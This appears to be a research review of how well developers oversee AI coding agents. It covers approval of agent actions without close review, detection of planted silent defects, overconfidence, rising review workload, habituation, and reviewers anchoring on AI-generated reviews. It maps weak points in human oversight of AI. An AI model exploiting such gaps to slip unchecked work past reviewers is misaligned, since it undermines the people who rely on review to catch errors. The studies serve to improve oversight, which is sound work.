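Developers who approve actions freely might make up for it in other ways, such as reading the finished code closely. Wu and colleagues asked the same people about both, so they could look for this. They recruited developers in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and implausibly fast answers.

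Respondents reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Overall, 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents needed to approve only one type of action freely to be counted, and doing so may be sensible when an agent cannot reach anything valuable. Even so, how carefully respondents reviewed code was a poor guide to how carefully they reviewed actions.

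Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that users who gave agents more autonomy had more protection in place. Greater autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and it was not significantly associated with any safeguard in 110 comparisons. This is some evidence against the favourable interpretation of Anthropic's data, that experienced users replace approval with other forms of control. It doesn't refute that interpretation, because 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and a survey can't establish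 how well they watched.

How much autonomy developers gave AI systems did not seem to depend on the stakes. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities, such as planning and testing, explained only 2%. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems gave approval without close review more often than other developers did.

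In the survey, 70% of people who knew of a security incident or a concerning practice often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy use could have explained both, and the association remained (odds ratio 2.76, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). Approving freely could still be the cause, since people who do so may have more incidents of their own to report.

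### Questioning a partner's suggestions

All of these results concern people who use agents, so they cannot show whether developers would be more sceptical of a person. Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes a direct comparison. Nineteen students with programming experience developed algorithms and built them into a shared project, twelve of them in human pairs and seven with GitHub Copilot. The students with Copilot were more likely to accept suggestions without evaluating them, assuming the code would work. The human pairs asked more critical questions and examined each other's contributions more carefully.

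Sven Apel, who led the research, attributes this to "a certain degree of complacency". With only thirteen working groups, a few unusual students could account for much of the difference. Conversation is also hard to compare with solitary work, because people usually have to voice their doubts about a colleague's idea but can delete Copilot's suggestion without saying anything. The comparison would be more convincing if both kinds of group had received the same faulty suggestions and the researchers had counted how many each kept.

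*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 868 scientists who write programs for their research. The best predictor of how productive they felt with an AI tool was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once, and those who accepted more tended to feel more productive. Scientists with less programming experience, and those who made less use of testing, code review and version control, also tended to feel more productive.

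O'Brien and colleagues infer that these scientists may judge productivity by how much code they generate rather than by whether they have validated it. Part of the link may come from the questionnaire, since one of its nine productivity statements was about producing more lines of code. Accepting a long block also doesn't prove that nobody checked it, as some scientists deliberately leave validation until later. Even so, feeling productive is a particularly poor guide to whether these users' code is correct. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) reports from interviews and usage logs that scientists often use these models for help with unfamiliar languages and libraries, where they are least likely to recognise a mistake.

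### Distrust without checking

Developers sound much warier of AI tools in surveys than they act in practice. Stack Overflow (2025), the question-and-answer site for programmers, received over 49,000 responses to its annual survey. Of the respondents, 84% used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76% a year earlier, but 46% didn't trust the accuracy of the output. Only 33% trusted it, down from 43% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

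These averages are weak evidence about the developers who rely on agents most. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample of developers, and that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Only 31% of respondents in 2025 said they used agents, compared with 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, according to Wu and colleagues. The 2025 survey also came out in July, months before the release of models that made agents markedly more reliable.

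More recent evidence suggests that heavy users trust AI tools considerably more than lighter users do. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, of whom 171 used coding agents at least monthly. Indexes of trust and use had a correlation of 0.58, so use accounted for about a third of the variation in trust. Part of this correlation comes from how trust was measured, because the trust index includes a statement about letting AI tools do more as one gains experience. But heavier users were also more likely to agree that, for many tasks, they trusted their AI tools more than themselves. Among all agent users, 36% agreed with that statement and 47% disagreed.

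Using agents may build trust, or people who already trust agents may use them more. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either is consistent with the fall in average trust that Stack Overflow found. The average can fall even as each person's trust grows if the newest users are the most sceptical.

By contrast, concern about becoming too reliant on AI tools was about as common among heavy users as among light ones in the survey by Ververs and colleagues. Overall, 58% of agent users had this concern. Evidently, people can trust a tool more than themselves and still worry about relying on it too much.

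Among agent users, 86% said that the final judgement on whether a change is ready to ship should rest mainly or entirely with a human. They split evenly on who should review the change for gaps, risks and problems, with 36% choosing mainly or entirely the human, 36% mainly or entirely the agent, and 28% both equally. A developer who makes the final decision but leaves the review to the agent can overrule the agent but has little independent evidence for doing so.

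Developers who distrust an AI system's work may still act rationally by not checking it. Checking is worthwhile only if it is expected to save more time than it takes, and distrust raises only the estimated chance of an error. Suppose a large change takes 15 minutes to review, a review finds one error in five, and a missed error takes up an hour of the developer's time. Even if the developer were certain that every change contained an error, a review would save only 12 minutes on average, less time than it takes.

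The developer may lose only a fraction of the total time lost to an error. If the company as a whole loses ten hours to the same error, reviewing is worthwhile for the company whenever more than one change in eight contains an error, even though the developer still loses time by reviewing. More distrust would not change this, because the developer's distrust is already as high as it could be. Better tools for finding errors, or a manager who counts review as part of the job, might change it.

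Developers describe this kind of pressure. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they only partly understood because rewriting it would have taken too long. 46% feared being blamed for code they couldn't fully follow or no longer saw as their own. Respondents who more readily approved code they only partly understood also felt somewhat more pressure to keep up with others.

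### Does human-like conversation inflate trust?

Coding agents explain themselves in fluent prose, apologise and ask questions, much as a colleague would. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* warns that describing agents in human terms, such as knowledge, beliefs and intentions, can mislead users about what the systems can do. This worry is plausible for developers, because a clear and confident explanation is weaker evidence of understanding from an agent than from a colleague if the agent's explanations are as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right.

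Some developers feel that they and the agent understand each other. Ververs and colleagues asked about "togetherness", the degree to which two partners share an understanding of the product, the goal and the way of working. Among the 140 agent users whose answers they could compare, about as many had their best experience of togetherness with an agent as with a human partner. Those who rated the human higher had, on average, done more pair programming with other people. The researchers didn't test whether developers who felt togetherness with an agent missed more of its errors.

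The Saarland experiment seems to conflict with the idea that seeming human raises trust, since the students questioned actual humans more than they questioned Copilot. Perhaps people trust software because it seems like a machine, as they would trust a calculator. If so, a more human manner might make them more sceptical. None of these studies varied how human the agent sounded while keeping its code the same. An experiment could give two groups the same code containing silent defects, with chatty first-person explanations for one group and terse technical notes for the other, and count the defects each group accepts.

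## How well developers find errors in an agent's work

Researchers usually plant errors to measure d, the chance that an inspection finds an existing error, because they need to know where the errors are.

### Following 71 silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and all knew some Python; 6 rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. Each participant had the agent write six short functions. Two were correct, two contained a silent defect, and two contained a fault that made the automated checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem.

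Participants worked in two rounds. Each round had one task of each kind, in an order that varied from person to person. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, ask the agent questions and reopen the full list of requirements. Each function had to pass the automated checks before they could submit it, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

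Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers could establish the outcome. The researchers worked out how far each attempt got from records of what participants typed, ran and asked.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that failed at this point |
|---|---|---|
| The code passed the automated checks | 71 | 6 |
| The participant made some further check | 65 | 23 |
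| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 26 | – |

In two more tasks, participants fixed the defect without a check aimed at a specific risk, at least once by reading and editing the code. That brings the total to 28.

Almost all participants did some checking. In the largest group of failures, 23 tasks, they ran only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its solution. When participants tested for something that could plausibly go wrong with the particular function, 88% of their checks exposed the defect. They then recognised 86% of the defects they had exposed and fixed 87% of those they recognised.

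Two-thirds of the failures (29 of 43) happened before the participant had tested any such risk. Most people who missed a defect therefore did so because they had produced no evidence, not because they had misread it. The boundaries between the stages depend partly on judgement, though. When a second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the participants' messages and tests, the two researchers agreed 75% of the time.

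### Why general checks miss what targeted checks find

The billing function that ignores refunds shows why the choice of test matters so much. These are the results of four possible tests, with invented amounts:

| Charges in the test | Correct balance | Balance from the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| 50 approved | 50 | 50 |
| 50 approved, 20 approved | 70 | 70 |
| 50 approved, 20 cancelled | 50 | 50 |
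| 50 approved, 50 refunded | 0 | 50 |

A developer could run any number of tests like the first three without seeing anything wrong. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible, since the requirements mention cancellations, but the faulty function happens to handle them correctly. The number of tests a developer runs is therefore a poor guide to d.

Some participants left the choice of tests to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. This can work, but the developer still has to understand what the tests cover and omit. By contrast, one participant noticed that the function was supposed to ignore capitalization but the supplied example didn't test this. They tested it themselves, and the function failed.

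The refund defect was the easiest of the six silent defects to find: 9 of the 12 people who had that task fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the defect in a function that merges overlapping class times in the same room. The agent had used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the function combined a class ending at ten and another starting at ten into a single booking. To expose this, a participant had to think of testing two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends. The overall detection rate of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

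That rate is not a good estimate for professional developers. Most participants were not expert programmers, they had never seen the code before, and nothing depended on the result. One participant said they put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. On the other hand, each task involved one short function with complete written requirements, whereas an agent at work may change dozens of files to meet a two-sentence request.

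### Shortcuts that working developers take

The experienced developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also relied on checks that would often miss a silent defect. They treated a good plan or passing tests as evidence of correct code, and skimmed the agent's work for anything odd. One looked over the method signatures (the names and inputs of functions) before submitting code, and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through a large pull request. These two checks can reveal a missing or superfluous component, but they wouldn't reveal the refund fault, because that function has the right name, inputs and place in the diagram.

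Developers may also skim the plans they later use as evidence. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without careful review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Spending little time on a plan can be a reasonable way to divide one's attention. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Even careful reading can miss a false assumption if nothing in the plan reveals it. Another practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

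Some developers simply trusted the agent when the work was beyond their knowledge. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues about working with an unfamiliar library: "I usually will have to trust the model."

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Checking everything takes a lot of work, especially because the agent may alter other parts of the code when it fixes a fault, and the developer then has to review the whole change again. Several interviewees relaxed their scrutiny mainly for prototypes, where errors do little harm. We cannot tell from interviews how many errors these shortcuts let through, and the experiment suggests only that some of the shortcuts are poor at catching silent defects.

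### Reviewing the tests instead of the code

One of those interviewees wanted people to review only the tests. This would leave far less to read, but people would have to be good at telling right tests from wrong ones.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) measured how well programmers can tell whether AI-generated assertions are correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold, for example if a list that should be sorted is out of order. The researchers showed short functions with AI-generated assertions about the results to 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer judged 10 assertions, about half of which were wrong.

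The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they caught errors about as often as they would have by guessing. Their approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If 90% of a model's assertions are correct, a programmer's approval raises the probability that a given one is correct only to about 93%.

One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, each of them once. A wrong assertion computed the expected answer from the first list without removing duplicates, so it rejected the correct answer if the first list contained the number 1 twice. Only 10% of programmers who saw this assertion realised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. For another function, about 82% rejected the assertion whether it was right or wrong, so a general habit of accepting AI output cannot explain all the results.

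Plain-English explanations didn't help on average, even when they described the assertion exactly, though Kaufman and Murali had expected them to. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to less accurate judgements than exact ones did, and made programmers more confident than having no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5). An agent's incomplete summary of its tests could therefore lead a reviewer to judge them less accurately and with more confidence.

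The researchers also asked 10 other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. They got 11 of the 50 wrong, and in 7 of those they had relied at least partly on intuition. When they thought an assertion was wrong, they usually looked for a specific input on which it would fail. The successful participants in the agent experiment similarly tried a case that would expose the fault.

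The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Kaufman and Murali expect their findings to apply to newer models because the findings concern how people understand assertions. The general difficulty probably carries over, but the exact rates may not, since newer models' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Wrong assertions were also far more common in the study than they should be in current work. If rarity makes people worse at finding code errors, as it does with targets in images, the detection rate at work could be below 49%.

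### Skill, feedback and warnings

Programming skill helped people catch an agent's mistakes, but experience with agents did not. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants who often delegated long tasks to AI systems did no better than those who rarely did. The size of the skill advantage is uncertain because there were so few beginners and advanced programmers that a single task changes either group's rate by seven or eight percentage points.

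Kaufman and Murali found no sign that programming experience, knowledge of Python or experience of writing assertions made people more accurate. Their result and the smaller experiment's could both be right if skill matters more when people must decide what to test and repair what they find than when they judge a single line they are shown. Or the apparent effect of skill in the smaller experiment may be partly luck. If the effect is real, developers who lose their programming skill through disuse will find fewer of their agents' errors, however well they know the tools.

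Detection improved within a single session. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three functions had performed. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised 54% of the defects, up from 31%. One participant said they had expected to pass all three tasks and checked more thoroughly after learning that they had failed one. Practice could account for some of the improvement. Developers also seldom get such prompt feedback at work, where a silent defect may surface months later or never.

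A visible failure may have a similar effect, but a single success afterwards seems to be enough to end it. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task since the failure.

This result needs a lot of caution. The 11 tasks came from six people, and only two of the six programming tasks appeared in both groups. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 9% detection rate is strangely low. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed about two in five. If the warning had merely worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that level. Perhaps a success straight after a failure is especially reassuring, or perhaps these six people were unusually unlucky or careless. Dissanayake and colleagues call the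 evidence suggestive.

### Confidence in faulty code

The participants mostly didn't know when they were likely to be wrong. If they had known, they could have made up for a low detection rate by asking for help or looking again. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks in which they failed to fix a silent defect. Average confidence was nearly as high after failures as after successes, at 4.12 against 4.30 in the first round and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were also about equally confident whether their judgements were right or wrong.

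Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. Their ratings averaged 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and their ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the task where they fixed the defect. But someone who always claimed to be thorough was not necessarily more thorough than someone with lower ratings.

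Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they dealt with the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. But Kaufman and Murali found a smaller gap in the same direction in a task that involved no repairs. Programmers took 123 seconds on average to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Much of the useful work may not show up when activity is monitored. In the agent experiment, participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it.

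Misplaced confidence in AI-written code predates coding agents. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with today's agent. Another 14 people worked without the assistant. Both groups could search the web, and most participants were students.

On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often than those without it. One task was to write a function that opens files only from a particular folder. The assistant's code often checked only that the file's path began with the folder's name, but such a path can still lead outside the folder. Only 12% of people with the assistant wrote a fully secure version, compared with 29% of those without it. The function opened the right files, so a quick trial would not have exposed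 the flaw.

Perry and colleagues' evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than their paper's fame suggests. After they adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for the number of statistical tests, the difference between people with and without the assistant was not statistically significant on any single task. With all tasks combined, it narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.056).

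People with the assistant nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, for every task. Within that group, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code, with average ratings of 4.0 against 1.5 on the folder task. Distrust may have led people to improve the code, since 87% of secure answers involved substantial changes to the assistant's output. Or people who knew about security may have both distrusted the assistant and known what to change. The study is too old to show what AI systems write today, but the two 2026 experiments found much the same thing about confidence with different tasks.

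### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Developers can misjudge even how long their work takes, which they could check with a clock. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For most tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools.

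Before each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts the developers' impression.

The developers estimated the time for individual tasks reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times both with and without AI, but they misjudged the difference that AI made. To judge that difference, they had to imagine doing the same task the other way, which nobody ever observes. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing output. Some also said that working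 with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time.

The trial provides only indirect evidence about how well developers find errors. It shows that experienced people can use AI for weeks without noticing that a belief about it is wrong. But people who make that mistake may still judge code well, because checking whether a function is correct doesn't require imagining how the work would have gone without AI. The developers were also selective about the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code they used. People who know a codebase this well may find many more faults than participants in short experiments do, but no errors were planted in the trial to test this.

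The tools and the way developers use them have changed since. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the 10 developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

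These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much.

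The slowdown measured in early 2025 therefore cannot be used to judge current tools. It is less clear whether developers have become better at judging their own speed. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. At the time of the survey, that trial was the only study METR knew of that had compared developers' estimates with measured times for the same people.

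Researchers are starting to compare people who use different models, instead of asking half of them to work without AI. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The computer measured the script's running time, so the result doesn't depend on participants' impressions of their own speed. But a faster script can still contain a silent defect, and running time alone wouldn't show whether the participant had missed it.

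## What AI reviewers and rising volume do to code review

Coding agents now give human reviewers more and larger changes to read, and an AI reviewer has often commented on a change before a person opens it. In the formula for escaped errors, the heavier workload mainly lowers c, the share of changes that people inspect. The AI's earlier comments mainly affect d, the chance that an inspection finds an error, because they influence where people look. The two effects often occur together, since teams that can't keep up with the volume tend to add an AI reviewer.

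### More changes to read

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for a 2026 report on code review. According to Kerner, half of them said that each developer opened at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown in size. These increases multiply, so a team that opened 25% more pull requests, each 20% larger, would give its reviewers 50% more to read. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't keep up.

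Other evidence suggests that work is moving from writing code to checking it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and found a shift from creating code to verifying it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. This rise could come from more careful reading, larger changes or longer waits.

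In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the code's intent, though not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Low confidence may be sensible caution and doesn't prove that reviewers miss more errors. Few organisations would know if they did, because only 22% of respondents said theirs tracked defects that reach production.

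An agent-written change can also take more work to review than a human-written one of the same size. A reviewer can ask a colleague why they chose an approach, but a person who submits an agent's work may not know why the agent chose its approach. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and used the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when generated code arrives without a rationale, adequate testing or an owner. Respondents were willing to review an AI-written pull request if it was limited in scope, came with evidence beyond the automated tests, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. These were stated preferences, partly about imagined scenarios, and a reviewer with a long queue may behave differently.

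Records of real reviews fit this account, though they don't prove it. Rahman et al. cite two studies of AI-generated code. Zhong et al. analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Duma et al. found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review. Both findings can be true if projects merge or ignore the easy changes and argue over the rest. Newcomers may also be affected. Afroz et al. estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors to open-source projects was 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions.

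### Whether checking tires people out

Developers describe checking AI output as tiring. One engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt obliged to read every line because they were accountable for it, and said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI." Repetition can also lead developers to put in less effort. A practitioner told Felder and colleagues that an agent's constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press Enter instead of discussing the plan.

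Guangrui Fan and colleagues tried to measure this burden in an experiment presented at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of the paper, 60 people completed three Python tasks, either without AI or with the same model provided as suggestions in the code, a chat, or structured prompts. The researchers built an index of "verification load" from failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches between windows or activities.

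AI help reduced participants' workload, sped them up and made their code more correct. Their stress and fatigue still rose from task to task, and the verification-load index accounted for part of the rise. Checking may not have caused the fatigue, since tired programmers may also pause more and make more failed attempts. Participants also wrote code with an assistant for a single session, whereas reviewers read other people's changes day after day. The experiment didn't test whether tired participants missed more errors, which matters most for oversight.

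### Do reviewers grow more lenient towards agents?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Most of the other reviews left comments without formally requesting changes.

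The researchers also sorted all the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done. From the least experienced tenth to the most experienced, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median delay between a pull request opening and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think changes waited longer in a queue and then got less active inspection. They consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation.

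In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June while the rate for agents rose, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so as far as size measures difficulty, reviewers weren't just approving easier changes.

But the agents may have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of the agents' code quality. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust good work would approve more often but inspect it just as closely. However, they measure inspection by comments, and a reviewer who reads better code just as carefully will find less to comment on. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but we would expect this under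 either explanation, because people usually write less when they have no objections.

A later analysis, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found approval rising for agents and not for people, but it used the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation. It also looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments, but such signs are hard to detect because the comments were short from the start (a median of 11 words) and reviewers differ greatly in what they comment on.

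Believing that AI wrote the code does not by itself seem to make reviewers careless. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed four pull requests written entirely by people, but researchers had labelled parts of them as AI-generated. The developers examined the labelled code as thoroughly as the rest and spent more time on it. A one-hour session can't show how people would treat the same label after months of good results.

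### When an AI review comes first

The best evidence on the effect of an early AI verdict comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They had 29 developers, all but one of them currently working in the profession, review small programs in Java or Python. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs, from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logical errors. They analysed 72 reviews, divided equally between three conditions:

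- The developer worked alone.
- The developer started from a review by GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments.
- The developer started from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves and had GPT-4 rephrase it, but presented it as automatically generated.

The AI review influenced where people looked. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code between them, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review and 407 for those who started from the complete review. People working alone often picked out places that others had passed over, while those with an automated review mostly stayed with the lines it mentioned.

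They also kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average. Their final reviews listed more problems than those of people working alone (11.8 against 7.7), but they were no more likely to find the planted ones. In both conditions, the median review found half of them. Two outside developers rated the problems from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (serious enough to block the change). The planted problems averaged 2.2, and the extra ones that GPT-4 suggested averaged 1.6. The serious errors GPT-4 missed included a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16.

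GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the reviewers who received them had then searched the code as effectively as those who worked alone, they would have found about half of the remaining 58%, for a total of 71%. They found about 50% in total, so they caught roughly one in seven of the problems that GPT-4 had missed. The calculation is rough because it combines averages with medians and because GPT-4 may have missed the hardest problems. But it suggests that the AI review largely replaced the reviewers' own search.

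The AI review didn't save time. Reviews took an average of 56 minutes with GPT-4's comments, 57 with the complete review and 42 without either, though the study was so small that these differences could be due to chance. Reviewers had to read the comments and check them against the code. Their confidence was about the same in all three conditions: 3.7 out of 5 with the comments, 3.8 with the complete review and 3.5 without either.

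People with GPT-4's review found as many of the planted problems as people without it, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes too far in describing these results as showing that an AI review is counterproductive as a starting point. However, the people with GPT-4's review did lose most of the benefit of having a second reviewer.

### A comment can also be a useful reminder

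Earlier comments don't always narrow a reviewer's attention. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers each review one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of them of the same type. Half the developers saw a comment, apparently from a previous reviewer, that pointed out one of those two. The study tested whether the comment would help them find the other bug of that type and distract them from the third.

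In one of the changes, the comment was about a missing check for null, a value that means "nothing here" and can crash a program. Reviewers seldom look for missing null checks on a function's inputs because they assume other code has already checked them. Thirteen of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment found the second bug of this kind, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. In the other change, the comment was about an unusual case that the program handled wrongly. Reviewers usually look for such cases anyway, and the comment made no clear difference.

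Spadini and colleagues found no evidence that either comment distracted people from the remaining bug, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the change with the null bugs, 14 of the 21 people who saw the comment found the other type of bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't see it.

The two experiments' results may differ because a single comment gives the reviewer an idea of what to look for without implying that anyone has checked the rest of the code. A full review with a dozen comments looks complete, so the reviewer may assume that lines without comments are fine. This would resemble the omission errors of Skitka's students, who missed events when their automated aid raised no alarm. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

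### Does the steering persist with current models?

No one appears to have published a repeat of Tufano and colleagues' 2024 experiment using a current model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) still cites that experiment in its warning against trusting AI reviews too much. The eye-tracking study used newer ideas about AI authorship but gave participants no AI verdict to follow.

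The steering may persist, because developers who started from the complete review also concentrated on the lines it mentioned. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the AI reviewer being poor. But developers now have far more experience with AI reviewers and may have learned where they fail. In a survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said AI comments were incomplete at least half the time. Developers who expect gaps have a reason to look for them, though the earlier evidence of developers distrusting AI output without checking it suggests that many won't.

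Even if steering persists, it does less harm when the AI reviewer is better. Suppose the AI finds 70% of errors and a person working alone finds 50%. If the person finds half of what the AI missed, the two together find 85%. If steering reduces that to one in seven, they find 74%. Most of the person's contribution is lost, but the result is still much better than the 50% the person would find alone. The higher total is no reassurance, though, if the errors the AI misses include the team's most harmful ones.

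### What AI reviewers find and miss

Human review was never a reliable way to catch problems. Developers working without AI in Tufano's experiment found only about half of the planted problems, and almost all the developers in Spadini's experiment missed the null bug. Human reviewers also get tired and skim large changes, whereas an AI reviewer can check the hundredth change of the day as thoroughly as the first.

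Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 real bugs from 98 established open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half the bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which people discovered later. The best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its top five comments on each change. Overall, it detected 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. A review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

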